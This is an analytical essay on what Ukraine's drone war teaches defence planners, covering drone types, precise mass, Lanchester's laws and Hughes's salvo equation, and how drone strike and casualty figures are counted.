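# Scale of forces or diffusion of technology: lessons of Ukraine's drone war for national defence planning

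## The question and the background it needs

Drone warfare is the use of uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and boats to find and attack an enemy. Armed forces have flown drones for decades, and the United States relied on them in its campaigns against militant groups after 2001, but Russia's war against Ukraine has greatly increased production. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of a single type. Russia and Iran also make drones in large numbers, and Yemen's Houthi movement has fired them at American warships. When nearly anyone can get an accurate weapon, defence planners have to ask what now gives a military an advantage.

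Much of the debate is about two phrases that people use in more than one sense. Scale of forces is the quantity a side can put into a war, which can mean soldiers or munitions. Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first had it to other states and armed groups. Someone who credits "technology" may mean that one side has better weapons, or only that it put ordinary ones to use sooner. A planner who confuses these meanings may spend money on the wrong thing.

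### Four answers that are easy to confuse

The oldest answer is that the side with more troops and more platforms (the tanks, ships and aircraft that carry weapons) has the advantage. Drones may increase losses, but the bigger country can sustain them for longer. Russia has fought much of the war as if this were true. By January 2026 it had suffered an estimated 1.2 million casualties and lost some 4,300 main battle tanks, according to *Eight Things to Know about the Russia-Ukraine War*, a primer from CISAC, a security-studies centre at Stanford University. It responded by refurbishing tanks designed decades ago and sending them to the front.

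Another answer is also about quantity, but of the cheap, accurate weapons a side makes and uses. On this view, production matters more than recruitment, and a country with a modest army and a large drone industry could hold off a much bigger neighbour.

Others emphasise quality, arguing that the side with better technology wins because its weapons can do what the enemy's cannot. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who used to run the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, gave Lindsay an example in *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*. Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, gave the United States a long lead over the Soviet Union. They were expensive and complicated, and there was no commercial market that might have helped others catch up.

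The remaining answer is the speed of adoption, meaning how quickly a technology spreads inside one armed force until units have the training, organisation and supplies to use it. Horowitz's example is Prussia, whose armies beat France in 1870 with the railway, the rifle and the telegraph. The Germans had invented none of these, but they had worked out how to fight with them. Britain invented the aircraft carrier but treated it as a spotter for its battleships. In a long war adoption never finishes, because the enemy keeps producing countermeasures. This answer therefore also covers the adaptation cycle, which is the time from a new weapon or countermeasure appearing to the other side fielding a reply. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, argues that adapting faster gives the decisive advantage. His *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) describes Ukrainian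 units that change their drones within weeks, sometimes days, of meeting a new problem at the front.

The four answers call for different policies. A government that believes troop numbers matter most would lean towards conscription and reserves, and one that believes in cheap weapons would lean towards factories and component supply. A government that believes in better technology will fund laboratories and restrict exports, and one that believes in speed will change how units train and buy equipment.

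Scale and diffusion are harder to tell apart in the evidence. A side may have more drones because it adopted them sooner, so a production figure alone is consistent with either explanation. Russia and Ukraine also copy each other, which shortens any technical lead before anyone can measure its effect. The useful cases are those where a side leads on one count and trails on the other. Ukraine is the best available, because it was short of infantry but organised around drones early. Horowitz declines to choose a single factor: "you can't just be big but not good, or good and not big".

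### Precision in place of numbers

Ukraine's drone war is testing the belief that accuracy can substitute for quantity. Soviet theorists developed an early version of this belief in the 1970s and 1980s. They expected networks linking sensors to precise conventional weapons, which they called reconnaissance-strike complexes, to give whoever had them first an advantage of more than ten to one. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment adopted the idea, renamed it the revolution in military affairs, and added that armies would have to reorganise to exploit the weapons. The Soviet Union never built the force its theorists had imagined. The United States came much closer, and its quick defeat of Iraq in 1991 became the standard proof of the idea.

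In the Second World War, as Horowitz told Lindsay, a dozen bombers might each drop dozens of bombs to knock out one factory, or several hundred bombs in total. Guidance cut that to one aircraft with a few bombs, then to one aircraft with one weapon, and eventually planners were choosing which window of a building to hit. If one guided bomb can replace several hundred unguided ones, an air force needs fewer aircraft and crews, and far fewer bombs in its depots.

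Western governments drew that conclusion. Zagorodnyuk says it led them to keep smaller forces and stockpiles over the following decades and to rely more and more on sophisticated weapons that took years to develop. Armies came to assume that their own aircraft would control the sky above them, and voters came to expect few casualties.

The arithmetic holds as long as targets are few and the enemy has no precise weapons of his own, and neither condition can now be assumed. Horowitz argues that a military with a small stock of superb weapons would quickly run out against an opponent with thousands of vehicles, depots and launchers. Guidance technology is now about fifty years old, so others have it too. For almost two years the Houthis fired drones costing $20,000 to perhaps $50,000 at American ships in the Red Sea, and the US Navy shot them down with missiles costing $2 million each. A rich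 country can sustain that exchange against a militia, but Horowitz doubts it could do so against Russia or China.

### Precise mass

Horowitz calls what has replaced the old arrangement precise mass. *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, defines it as the high-volume use of low-cost, increasingly autonomous systems with accurate guidance. Three developments made it possible. Precision guidance spread, commercial manufacturers learned to produce suitable parts in bulk, and software took over some of the work of flying and aiming. Even a fairly poor state can now have a crude form of both mass and precision, whereas the bomber fleets of 1944 had only mass and the Western forces of the 1990s had only precision.

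The individual weapons are usually worse than their expensive equivalents. Horowitz grants that few one-way attack drones are as good as an American Tomahawk cruise missile. They compensate by being quick to make and attritable, meaning cheap enough that the owner expects to lose them. Russia has advertised a goal of up to 1,000 Geran-2 attack drones a day in 2026. Lockheed Martin hopes to reach about 500 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles a year, after several years of investment. Russia may miss its goal, and a Geran could not do the missile's job against a well-defended warship, but the gap in output is wide enough to matter for any target that a Geran can hit. By Horowitz and Kahn's count, the United States spends less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding such weapons.

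Precise mass covers more than drones. Zagorodnyuk includes moderately priced missiles and Russia's glide bombs, which are accurate and cheap to deliver. He also answers the most common objection, that Ukraine's drones are a substitute for air power it lacks and hold no lessons for countries with strong air forces. He concedes that Ukraine turned to drones because it could not contest the sky by conventional means, and that it relied on them more as it ran short of infantry. But he replies that wealthy forces have since met the same weapons. When nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, the defenders spent far more on stopping them than the drones had cost. This is a fair reply about defence, but it does less to show that a country with a strong air force should attack the way Ukraine does. Zagorodnyuk thinks the change amounts to a new revolution in military affairs,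 while Horowitz considers the argument over the word "revolution" a distraction.

### The kinds of drone

The word "drone" now covers machines with very little in common. Horowitz and Kahn recommend sorting them by the older weapon each one replaces or supplements, and by how serious it would be to lose the drone.

The FPV (first-person-view) drone is at the short-range end. It is a small aircraft that a pilot, usually wearing goggles, steers by the view from its camera, most often into a target. A basic one costs a few hundred dollars. FPV drones do much of what artillery and anti-tank missiles used to do near the front line, and at times they have filled in when Ukraine was short of shells. Some trail an optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands, which makes them immune to electronic warfare, the jamming or faking of the radio and satellite signals that drones depend on. Small surveillance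 drones find targets for them. One Ukrainian serviceman told Molloy that his unit had modified a commercial quadcopter with a range of 3 kilometres so that it could fly 15 kilometres out and return.

Mid-range strike drones attack targets roughly 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front, where an army keeps its depots, headquarters, air defences and reserves. NATO forces would normally use crewed aircraft or long-range missiles against these targets, but both are scarce, and good air defences make crewed flights dangerous. Zagorodnyuk therefore considers mid-range drones especially relevant to NATO.

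One-way attack drones fly further than the other types and destroy themselves on arrival. The model for the type is Iran's Shahed-136, which costs $20,000 to $50,000 and can reach targets up to 2,000 kilometres away. Russia's version is the Geran. These drones take the place of cruise missiles but have none of a good cruise missile's protection, so attackers fly them low or send them in large numbers. Russia has recently launched almost a thousand in a night. Ukraine uses long-range drones against targets deep inside Russia.

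Interceptor drones destroy other drones in flight. Their value lies in their low price, typically a few thousand dollars each. Even the Coyote, an inexpensive interceptor by American standards, costs $125,000 a shot, and an advanced Patriot missile costs about $4 million.

On land, uncrewed vehicles carry supplies, scout and sometimes attack. At sea, Ukraine, which has almost no navy, has used explosive drone boats and missiles to sink or badly damage 29 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, by CISAC's count. Large reusable drones such as Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 cost millions of dollars and are used in place of crewed aircraft, mainly against opponents with weak air defences.

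The boundaries between these types are already shifting. Until Ukraine restricted the practice in February 2026, Russian operators used the Starlink satellite network to steer long-range drones by live video, so a weapon with the range of a missile could be flown like an FPV drone.

### What "AI-enabled" covers

When manufacturers or officials call a system AI-enabled, they may mean software on the drone or software in the command network, and the two have different functions.

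Software on the drone can navigate without satellite signals, recognise objects in the camera picture, or provide terminal guidance, which means steering the drone through the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. Jamming tends to cut the pilot's link near the target, but a drone with terminal guidance still has a chance of hitting. Autonomy is the degree to which a weapon does any of this without a person. The term is informative only when the task is specified, because a drone that navigates by itself may still depend entirely on a human to choose its target. Zagorodnyuk, who is otherwise enthusiastic about new technology, judges fully autonomous weapons immature and says that most of the intelligence in drone warfare is still human.

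In the command network, software gathers and sorts information. Ukraine's Delta system, which grew out of volunteer projects that began in 2014, combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, intercepted signals and individual soldiers into one shared picture of the battlefield. The time between seeing a target and shooting at it can fall to minutes, occasionally seconds. Much of this speed comes from good connections and shared data, and would exist without AI. AI is involved when a program, instead of an analyst, sifts the reports and suggests what they mean. Horowitz calls this decision support and warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting an algorithm more than its record justifies. He also expects large benefits from more routine uses in supply and paperwork.

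Very little of this depends on the most advanced AI models. "You don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons," Horowitz told Lindsay.

### The war from 2022 to December 2026

Russia attacked from the north, east and south on 24 February 2022 and a month later occupied about 27 per cent of Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had driven it back from Kyiv by early April, and in the autumn they retook the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson, while Russia, its losses mounting, called up some 300,000 reservists. The front moved much less after that. The Council on Foreign Relations' timeline, *Ukraine’s Struggle for Independence in Russia’s Shadow*, lists Russia's capture of Bakhmut in May 2023 after nearly a year of fighting, a Ukrainian offensive that summer that made only small gains against mines and trenches, the loss of Avdiivka in February 2024, Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region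 that August, and a summit between Presidents Trump and Putin in Alaska in August 2025 that produced no agreement. By early 2026 Russia held 19 to 20 per cent of the country. That October it lost more ground than it gained for the second month in a row, according to figures from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, reported in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026). *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres in November, and that Ukraine's General Staff put Russian dead and seriously wounded for the month at 68,104. The casualty count is less reliable than the territorial figures because it comes from one of the combatants. American-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough. By 4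 December no date had been set for another round, and Russian drones and missiles were striking Kyiv daily, according to *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026).

Iran launched thousands of one-way attack drones in the first two weeks of the war that the United States and Israel have fought against it since early 2026. American forces attacked with LUCAS, a drone the Pentagon had reverse-engineered from the Shahed.

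## How numbers and accuracy turn into combat power

Planners who must choose between more soldiers and better weapons need a way to compare the two. Military analysts have used simple equations for this since the early twentieth century, and two sets recur in the argument about drones. Lanchester's laws describe a steady exchange of gunfire. Hughes's salvo equation describes weapons that arrive in a burst and that the defender can shoot down on the way. Extra numbers are worth much more under some of these equations than under others, so it matters which one best fits a war fought with drones.

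### Lanchester's laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester set out his laws in an article of October 1914, which he reprinted in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). He argued that when men fought with swords, a general who brought twice as many men as his enemy still had roughly equal numbers striking blows, because each man could usually fight only one other. With rifles, everyone in the larger force can shoot at the smaller one, so the smaller force takes more fire per person and has fewer people to return it.

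Let A and B be the number of fighters on each side. Let a be the number of enemies that one of A's fighters puts out of action in an hour, and b the same for B. With aimed fire, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the top equation by aA and the bottom one by bB makes the right-hand sides identical, so aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, A wins. Lanchester called this the n-square law, because a force's strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of their number. In his example, 1,000 men fight two groups of 500 equally good men, one after the other, and destroy both while losing only 293. If the two groups had fought together, the battle would have been even.

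If B outnumbers A by 300 to 100, each of A's soldiers must be nine times as effective as each of B's to match B, because the square of 300 is nine times the square of 100. The disadvantage counts twice because each of A's soldiers faces three enemies, while B's soldiers each face only a third of a soldier on average.

Unaimed fire gives a different result. A gunner shelling a wood without seeing anyone in it hits more people if more people are there, so losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of guns:

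dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Under the linear law, aA − bB stays constant, so a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness per unit to match its opponent. This is because the larger side has more guns but also offers more targets. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) concludes that a modest increase in soldiers can make up for poor fighting ability under the square law but not under the linear law.

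Lanchester also asked how many machine-gunners could replace 1,000 riflemen if each gunner did the damage of sixteen riflemen. His law gives 250, compared with about 63 by simple division. With a quarter as many men to aim at, the enemy directs four times as much fire at each one, so a gunner lasts a quarter as long and does the damage of only four riflemen. If the enemy cannot see the gunners and fires at the general area, each gunner's value rises back towards that of sixteen riflemen.

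Drone crews are often in that favourable position. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) follows the usual classification, which puts direct fire under the square law and modern indirect fire under a linear law. An FPV crew fits neither category, because it sits under cover well behind the front like an artillery battery but picks out a single truck through a camera like a rifleman. The troops around the truck may only be able to shell the area where they think the crew is hiding. Analysts have used this asymmetry since the 1960s to model guerrilla ambushes, and it helps explain how a small force can hold off a larger exposed one for as long as it stays hidden.

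Scale can mean more drones or more crews, and the two have different effects under Lanchester's square law. In Lanchester's terms, the crew is the fighter and the drone is its ammunition. Giving the same crews twice as many drones can at best double a, and so double the side's strength. Doubling the number of crews, each with a full supply of drones, doubles A and so quadruples the side's strength. A country that builds drones faster than it trains crews gets the smaller gain.

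### Hughes's salvo equation

Lanchester was not the first to find the square law. J. V. Chase, a lieutenant in the US Navy, derived an equivalent in 1902, and the Navy kept his paper secret until 1972. Chase was interested in ships, so he included staying power, the number of hits a ship can take before it stops fighting. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School recovered this history in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992) while looking for something better suited to missiles. A ship's guns fire a stream of shells that nobody can stop in flight. Missiles come in a salvo, defenders can destroy some of them, and a few hits may be enough. Hughes's basic equation is:

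losses of B = (well-aimed shots from A − shots B can stop) ÷ hits needed to put one unit of B out of action

B's losses are zero if it can stop everything that arrives, and they can never exceed the number of units it has. Hughes counted units put out of action because sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as disabling it, and a ship that cannot fight is no longer a threat.

An attack drone is more like one of Hughes's missiles than a bullet because it goes after a particular target, does serious damage if it gets there, and can be shot down. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *punching combats equations* (1991), Jeffrey Cares, one of Hughes's students, described salvo exchanges as pulses of combat power rather than continuous attrition. The missile comparison is loosest when crews send FPV drones one at a time, as they often do. The equation still applies then, but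 to a series of very small salvos that must each get past the defence separately.

Hughes distinguishes defences that defeat a limited number of incoming weapons from those that defeat a fixed share. Guns and interceptors can destroy only so many weapons, and the rest get through. Decoys and other deceptions make the same share of a salvo miss, however large it is. Jamming a drone's radio link works mostly in this second way. An attacker can therefore overwhelm guns by sending more drones, but a jammer that defeats nine in ten will also defeat nine in ten of the extra drones. A countermeasure to jamming, such as terminal guidance or an optical fibre, raises the value of every drone in the salvo.

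Hughes drew two general conclusions from the equation. The first is that numerical superiority is the most consistent advantage a force can have. In *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, Hughes (1995) calculates that ships with twice the striking power, twice the defences and twice the staying power of their opponents only achieve parity against twice as many ships. But the second conclusion is that when weapons become powerful compared with what their targets can survive, the stronger side can no longer count on winning. If each side could destroy the other with one salvo, the side that finds its enemy and fires first will win, even if it is smaller. Hughes later added a scouting term to the equation, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the well-aimed shots. A network that finds targets quickly increases this term, so the speed with which a force sees and shoots can matter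 as much as the size of its stockpile.

### Forty drones against five vehicles

In a hypothetical example of the equation, an attacker launches 40 drones at a group of five vehicles. The vehicles and the troops with them can stop 20 drones in total, and disabling a vehicle takes two hits. A drone "arrives" if it reaches the target area under control, before the defenders start shooting.

| Drones launched | Share arriving | Drones arriving | Hits after defenders stop up to 20 | Vehicles lost |
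|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 50% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 65% | 26 | 6 | 3 |
| 40 | 75% | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| 200 | 15% | 30 | 10 | 5 |

Raising the arrival rate from 15 to 50 per cent achieves nothing, because the defenders can still stop every drone. Raising it to 75 per cent destroys the whole group. The number of drones that arrive is the number launched multiplied by the arrival rate, so an attacker stuck at 15 per cent can get the same result by launching 200 drones instead of 40. Better guidance is worth buying if it costs less than the 160 extra drones and the people to fly them. If each drone needs its own pilot, that means 160 more pilots, which a country short of soldiers may be unable to find at any price. The defender can bring its losses back to zero with enough guns or interceptors to stop 30 drones, but the cost of stopping each one then becomes a problem.

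The threshold would be less sharp in practice than the table suggests, because chance affects the result. *Effective Attacks In The Salvo Combat Model* (2006), by Michael Armstrong, an operations researcher at Carleton University in Canada, gives the example of a ship that can stop three missiles and survive two hits but not a third. With fixed values, three good missiles do nothing and six destroy it. When Armstrong let the quality of the defence, the accuracy of the missiles and the damage from each hit vary at random, the sharp corners in the results became an S-shaped curve. Small salvos then did a little damage on average, and a salvo of exactly the right size often fell short. The same is true of the vehicles. If each of the 40 drones has an independent 75 per cent chance of arriving, 30 or more will arrive a little under 60 per cent of the time, so a commander who wanted to be confident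 of the result would need to send more than 40.

The table assumes that the vehicles pool their defences. If they are too far apart for that, each can stop only four drones, and the six that arrive in the top row are enough to destroy one vehicle if they all attack the same one. Armstrong finds more generally that a weak attacker facing scattered targets with strong active defences does better to concentrate on a few of them, since a salvo spread evenly may be stopped everywhere.

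Thresholds of this kind also appear in more elaborate models. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulates 50 attacking drones against between 1 and 70 defending ones, recalculating the defenders' best paths each time. The aim is to find the critical defender count, the smallest number that brings the chance of losing the protected target to practically zero. Modest changes in weapon effectiveness shift this number, as does the choice among three ways of calculating losses. Planners can expect a threshold to exist, but they have reason to doubt any exact figure for it.

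### Which law applies where

Erik Davis, a US Army colonel, argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (US Army War College, 2025) that both models still hold, but in different parts of the battlefield. He borrows the idea of a zone of contestation from the military researcher Jack Watling. This is the wide area in which each side can find and hit the other. Drones and missiles do much of the killing there, so the salvo equation applies, and Davis concludes that troops should spread out. To take or hold a position, however, they have to come together and outgun the people in front of them. For that short period Lanchester's law applies and numbers matter a great deal, provided the attackers have first suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors.

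An assault therefore depends on timing. Troops cross the contested zone dispersed, gather quickly, seize the objective and scatter again before the enemy's drones return. Davis quotes Watling's observation that an infantry company may succeed in its attack and then lose catastrophically. He uses the term "mass effect" for the problem that an army needs mass to take ground but becomes an easier target when it concentrates.

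Davis's case for cheap drones rests partly on cost. The price of one Javelin, the American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, would buy more than 130 FPV drones. He calculates that even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the drones deliver thirteen times the effect for the same money, at more than four times the range. In another of his examples, a single operator flying one drone at a time could make six attempts to hit an approaching tank before it came close enough to fire back.

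The comparison correctly favours drones but probably overstates their advantage. Thirteen successes from 130 drones equal thirteen Javelins only if each success does as much as a Javelin hit. If it took five successful drones to stop a tank, the ratio would fall from thirteen to less than three. The comparison also leaves out the pilots, who have to make 130 flights where a missile team fires once. At Davis's own success rate of one in ten, six attempts have a 47 per cent chance of producing at least one success, so the tank example is less one-sided than it sounds. Those are still poor odds for the tank's crew, and the tank costs vastly more than six drones.

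Hughes's advice to disperse also depends on the defences being weak. In the salvo equation, each extra unit adds to the number of shots the group can stop. Ten of the vehicles in the worked example could together stop 40 drones and would lose nothing to an attack that destroys five. Hughes doubted the value of concentration where one attacker could put several targets out of action, as is usual when vehicles have little protection against drones. If armies find cheap and plentiful ways to shoot down drones, keeping together could become sensible again, at least for units that can cover one another. Spreading out would still make troops harder to find, an advantage the basic equation leaves out.

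### How the equations fit real battles

The best evidence for Lanchester's laws comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 1945. J. H. Engel tested the square law in 1954 against daily records of American strength over the 36-day battle, and later researchers repeated the test. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a recent reassessment in which the square law has an R² of 0.99, meaning that it accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in the data. But the linear law reaches 0.90, and the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not the enemy's, reaches 0.94. Because three incompatible laws all fit this well, the fit is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. Iwo Jima was also unusually close to Lanchester's assumptions, with a cut-off garrison on a small island fighting almost to the last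 man.

Lanchester's laws have fitted larger land battles much less well. Researchers have daily figures for two of these battles, the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the battle of Kursk between German and Soviet forces in 1943. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that the square, linear and logarithmic laws all fitted poorly and that none was consistently better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) found that neither the square nor the linear law fitted the full campaign. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) also reports that the equations failed when tested on data from both battles.

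The most detailed review, *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010), describes how earlier researchers had used the same Ardennes data to support the linear law, the logarithmic law and a mixture of both. One team fitted the Kursk data much better by dividing the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared positions, counterattacks and withdrawal, which raised the R² to about 0.8 for all three laws. However, using the average losses in each phase also gave 0.8, so force size explained almost none of the remaining variation in losses once the kind of fighting was known.

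Pincombe and colleagues then ran their own tests on Kursk and found that the Soviet share of losses rose as Soviet strength increased relative to German strength, with a correlation of 0.70. The square law predicts the opposite. One possible reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect the hardest fighting, but the researchers doubt that this explains all of it. They found a better predictor in the tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers present, which had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. For most of the battle, the tonnage was unrelated to the number of German soldiers.

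Lanchester used the number of soldiers as a proxy for the volume of fire, but the two diverged at Kursk. They may diverge further in a drone war, because a few crews with plenty of drones can do more damage than a battalion that has run out of them. The Kursk result comes from two weeks of one battle, and heavy firing may partly reflect heavy fighting rather than cause it. Even so, it suggests that drones and shells delivered to the front are a better measure of scale for planners than the number of troops there.

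Hughes gives two reasons why land battles fit the square law badly. Defenders choose their ground and dig in, which makes each of them more effective than the same soldier in the open. Fire also forces troops to keep their heads down, so they cannot shoot or advance, and an army can win a position this way without heavy losses on either side. Ships have no trenches and their crews rarely stop firing out of fear, so Hughes expects naval combat to fit better. Horwood, MacKay and Price, in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, examined several air campaigns and found no square law in them. Numbers and losses were related differently for attackers and defenders, so planners should be careful about applying a symmetrical formula to drones and the people trying to shoot them down.

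From the start, critics objected that Lanchester's equations left out morale. He accepted that no equation could capture morale or leadership, just as a wine's weight does not reveal its quality. But he pointed out that governments and newspapers constantly compared the sizes of armies, and that anyone who counted troops had already accepted a mathematical treatment of war, though a cruder one.

The basic equations are harder to apply to a long war than to a two-week battle. They leave out reinforcements, so the side with the worse exchange of losses shrinks until it disappears. Russia has taken enormous casualties and kept fighting because it has kept replacing them, so a realistic model would need a recruitment rate and a production rate for each side. The coefficients a and b also change over time. Lucas and Turkes found that no version of the law with constant effectiveness fitted very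 well even at Kursk, where the weapons hardly changed from one day to the next. In Ukraine, by Davis's account, each side often counters the other's innovations in electronic warfare in less than twelve weeks, so an effectiveness figure measured in spring could be badly wrong by autumn.

The salvo equation has had less testing. Hughes describes a thesis by T. R. Beall, who checked simple models against historical naval battles. The models reproduced the results well when Beall entered which ships had fired, when they opened fire, what they aimed at and how often they hit. Without that information, no model could have predicted the battles, however detailed it was. Hughes therefore recommends the equation for comparing designs and tactics rather than for forecasting. None of these studies applies it to drones attacking troops on land. A proper test would need records of how many drones each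 side launched at a group of targets, how many arrived, how many the defenders stopped and how many hits it took to put each target out of action.

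## How drones have changed the front line, and what they have not

Ukrainian drone crews film their strikes, and the defence ministry counts them. Ukrainian officials cite the very large totals to argue that drones now do nearly all the killing. Accounts from people who have flown the drones, and from analysts who have spent time with front-line units, suggest that mines, artillery and infantry contribute more than the totals indicate.

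### From constant observation to scattered troops

A drone-saturated front depends on constant observation by surveillance drones and other sensors that feed networks such as Ukraine's Delta. Attackers can seldom achieve surprise under these conditions, according to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. Ukrainian units often spot Russian troops assembling in time to mine the expected route of attack.

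Once the attackers move, drone crews strike them, usually long before they meet any Ukrainian soldiers. The crews can also choose targets such as the engineering vehicles that clear a path through a minefield. If they destroy those on the approach, the tanks behind cannot get through. Massing troops against one sector no longer isolates its defenders, because crews in neighbouring sectors can send drones to help.

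An attack that survives this far tends to run out of supplies. Advancing troops use up fuel and ammunition quickly, and trucks on a known road are easier to hit than soldiers under cover. Defenders also struggle to get supplies. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* reports that in July 2025 Russian drones were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, and that troops there had to bring up supplies on foot.

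Ukraine now uses ground robots for some supply, evacuation and other missions, more than 7,000 of them in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). The chief doctor of a Kharkiv military hospital told Reuters that the average medical evacuation took more than three days. The Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press reports that FPV drones have also changed the casualty ratio, from the traditional one dead for every three wounded to two dead for every one wounded.

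Both armies have spread out in response to drones. The Institute for the Study of War estimates in *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) that the most dangerous zone extends 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line, and that neither army can mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of it. Russian commanders therefore send one to three soldiers at a time to slip between thinly held Ukrainian positions. Those who survive gather behind the defenders and attack a strongpoint, usually as a squad. The Ukrainians often stay in positions the Russians have passed, so the two sides' posts are intermingled, with no continuous line between them.

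Russia suffers heavy casualties for the ground it takes this way. Re: Russia, an analysis site, calculates that a year of offensive operations gained Russia 4,000 to 5,000 square kilometres for more than 400,000 killed and wounded, or roughly 100 people per square kilometre. Russia's advance has since slowed. It took only about 260 square kilometres between February and July 2026, barely a fifth of its gains in the same months of 2025, according to figures in Euromaidan Press' *New way of war* (2026).

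Tanks have largely stopped crossing open ground. Valentyn Bohdanov, a Ukrainian tank commander, told Reuters that he keeps his T-72 hidden under netting and uses it as a stationary gun. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said that small infantry assaults had mostly replaced armoured attacks, though tanks still fight in towns and in bad weather.

### Control of the air, layer by layer

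Western armies expected to get past strong defences by first winning control of the air. In NATO's terms, a side has air superiority when it can operate at a given time and place without prohibitive interference from the enemy, and air supremacy when the enemy cannot interfere effectively at all. Both definitions assume a contest between fairly small numbers of expensive aircraft. The winner could then move ground troops in reasonable safety.

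Zagorodnyuk argues that the air over Ukraine has split into layers, and that control of one layer does not bring control of the others. Reconnaissance drones fly at high altitude, long-range attack drones lower down, and small tactical drones tens or hundreds of metres above the ground. Defending each layer takes different sensors and weapons. A side could therefore clear the sky of enemy jets and still lose its trucks to FPV drones, while an army whose jets cannot fly freely can still watch and strike with drones from lower layers. On this account, air superiority still exists, but only within a band of altitudes and for limited periods, and it no longer guarantees that troops can move.

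The war in Ukraine supports only part of this argument. It shows that drones can dominate the air at low altitude when neither side controls the air higher up. Neither side's jets have been able to attack the other's drone crews, depots and workshops at will, so the war does not show what would happen to a drone force under such attacks.

### Who counts the casualties

According to Zagorodnyuk, drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel and cause more than 80 per cent of enemy casualties. On these figures, the average member of a drone unit inflicts sixteen times as many casualties as the average member of any other unit. That overstates the difference, because the other 80 per cent includes medics, drivers, and the infantry whose positions the Russians must come into the open to attack.

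The change since 2022 is still very large. Artillery caused about 80 per cent of casualties at the start of the full-scale war, according to Euromaidan Press. Drones caused less than 10 per cent in 2022 and up to 80 per cent in 2025, according to a French Institute of International Relations study cited by Reuters.

Ukraine's government supplies the most detailed numbers. It logged 819,737 drone strikes and 240,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded in 2025 (Army Technology, 2026). The casualties equal 29 per cent of the strikes, so most strikes were probably on other targets. By 22 June 2026 the defence ministry had verified more than 800,000 further targets that year and about 167,000 Russians killed or seriously wounded, according to Шподарева (2026) in *Дрони стали головною зброєю* ("Drones have become the main weapon"). Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, credited drones with over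 90 per cent of all hits. In September, after leaving office, he put their share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent, according to Thomas (2026) in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. These percentages measure different things. Strike counts can also exceed losses, because five drones that hit one truck may count as five strikes although the army loses only one truck and perhaps one driver.

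Ukrainian officials review drone video to confirm strikes, and units then earn points that vary with the target. A Russian combat drone is worth more than a tank. Requiring video makes it harder to invent strikes, but it favours weapons that carry a camera. An FPV drone films its own approach, while a hit by a mine or shell is recorded only if a drone happens to be watching. Fedorov has described a similar data system for artillery regiments as a later step, so drones and artillery have not been competing on equal terms. Jamming is even harder to credit because a drone that crashes harmlessly leaves little to film.

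The points also give units a reason to claim the final blow. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on an FPV team in the Donbas, where the vast majority of sorties went against targets that had already been hit, usually by a mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone. If the FPV crew's video showed a destroyed target, a reviewer could easily credit the FPV with all the damage. Counts of drone strikes also understate the role of surveillance drones, because they leave out the artillery fire, much of which those drones direct.

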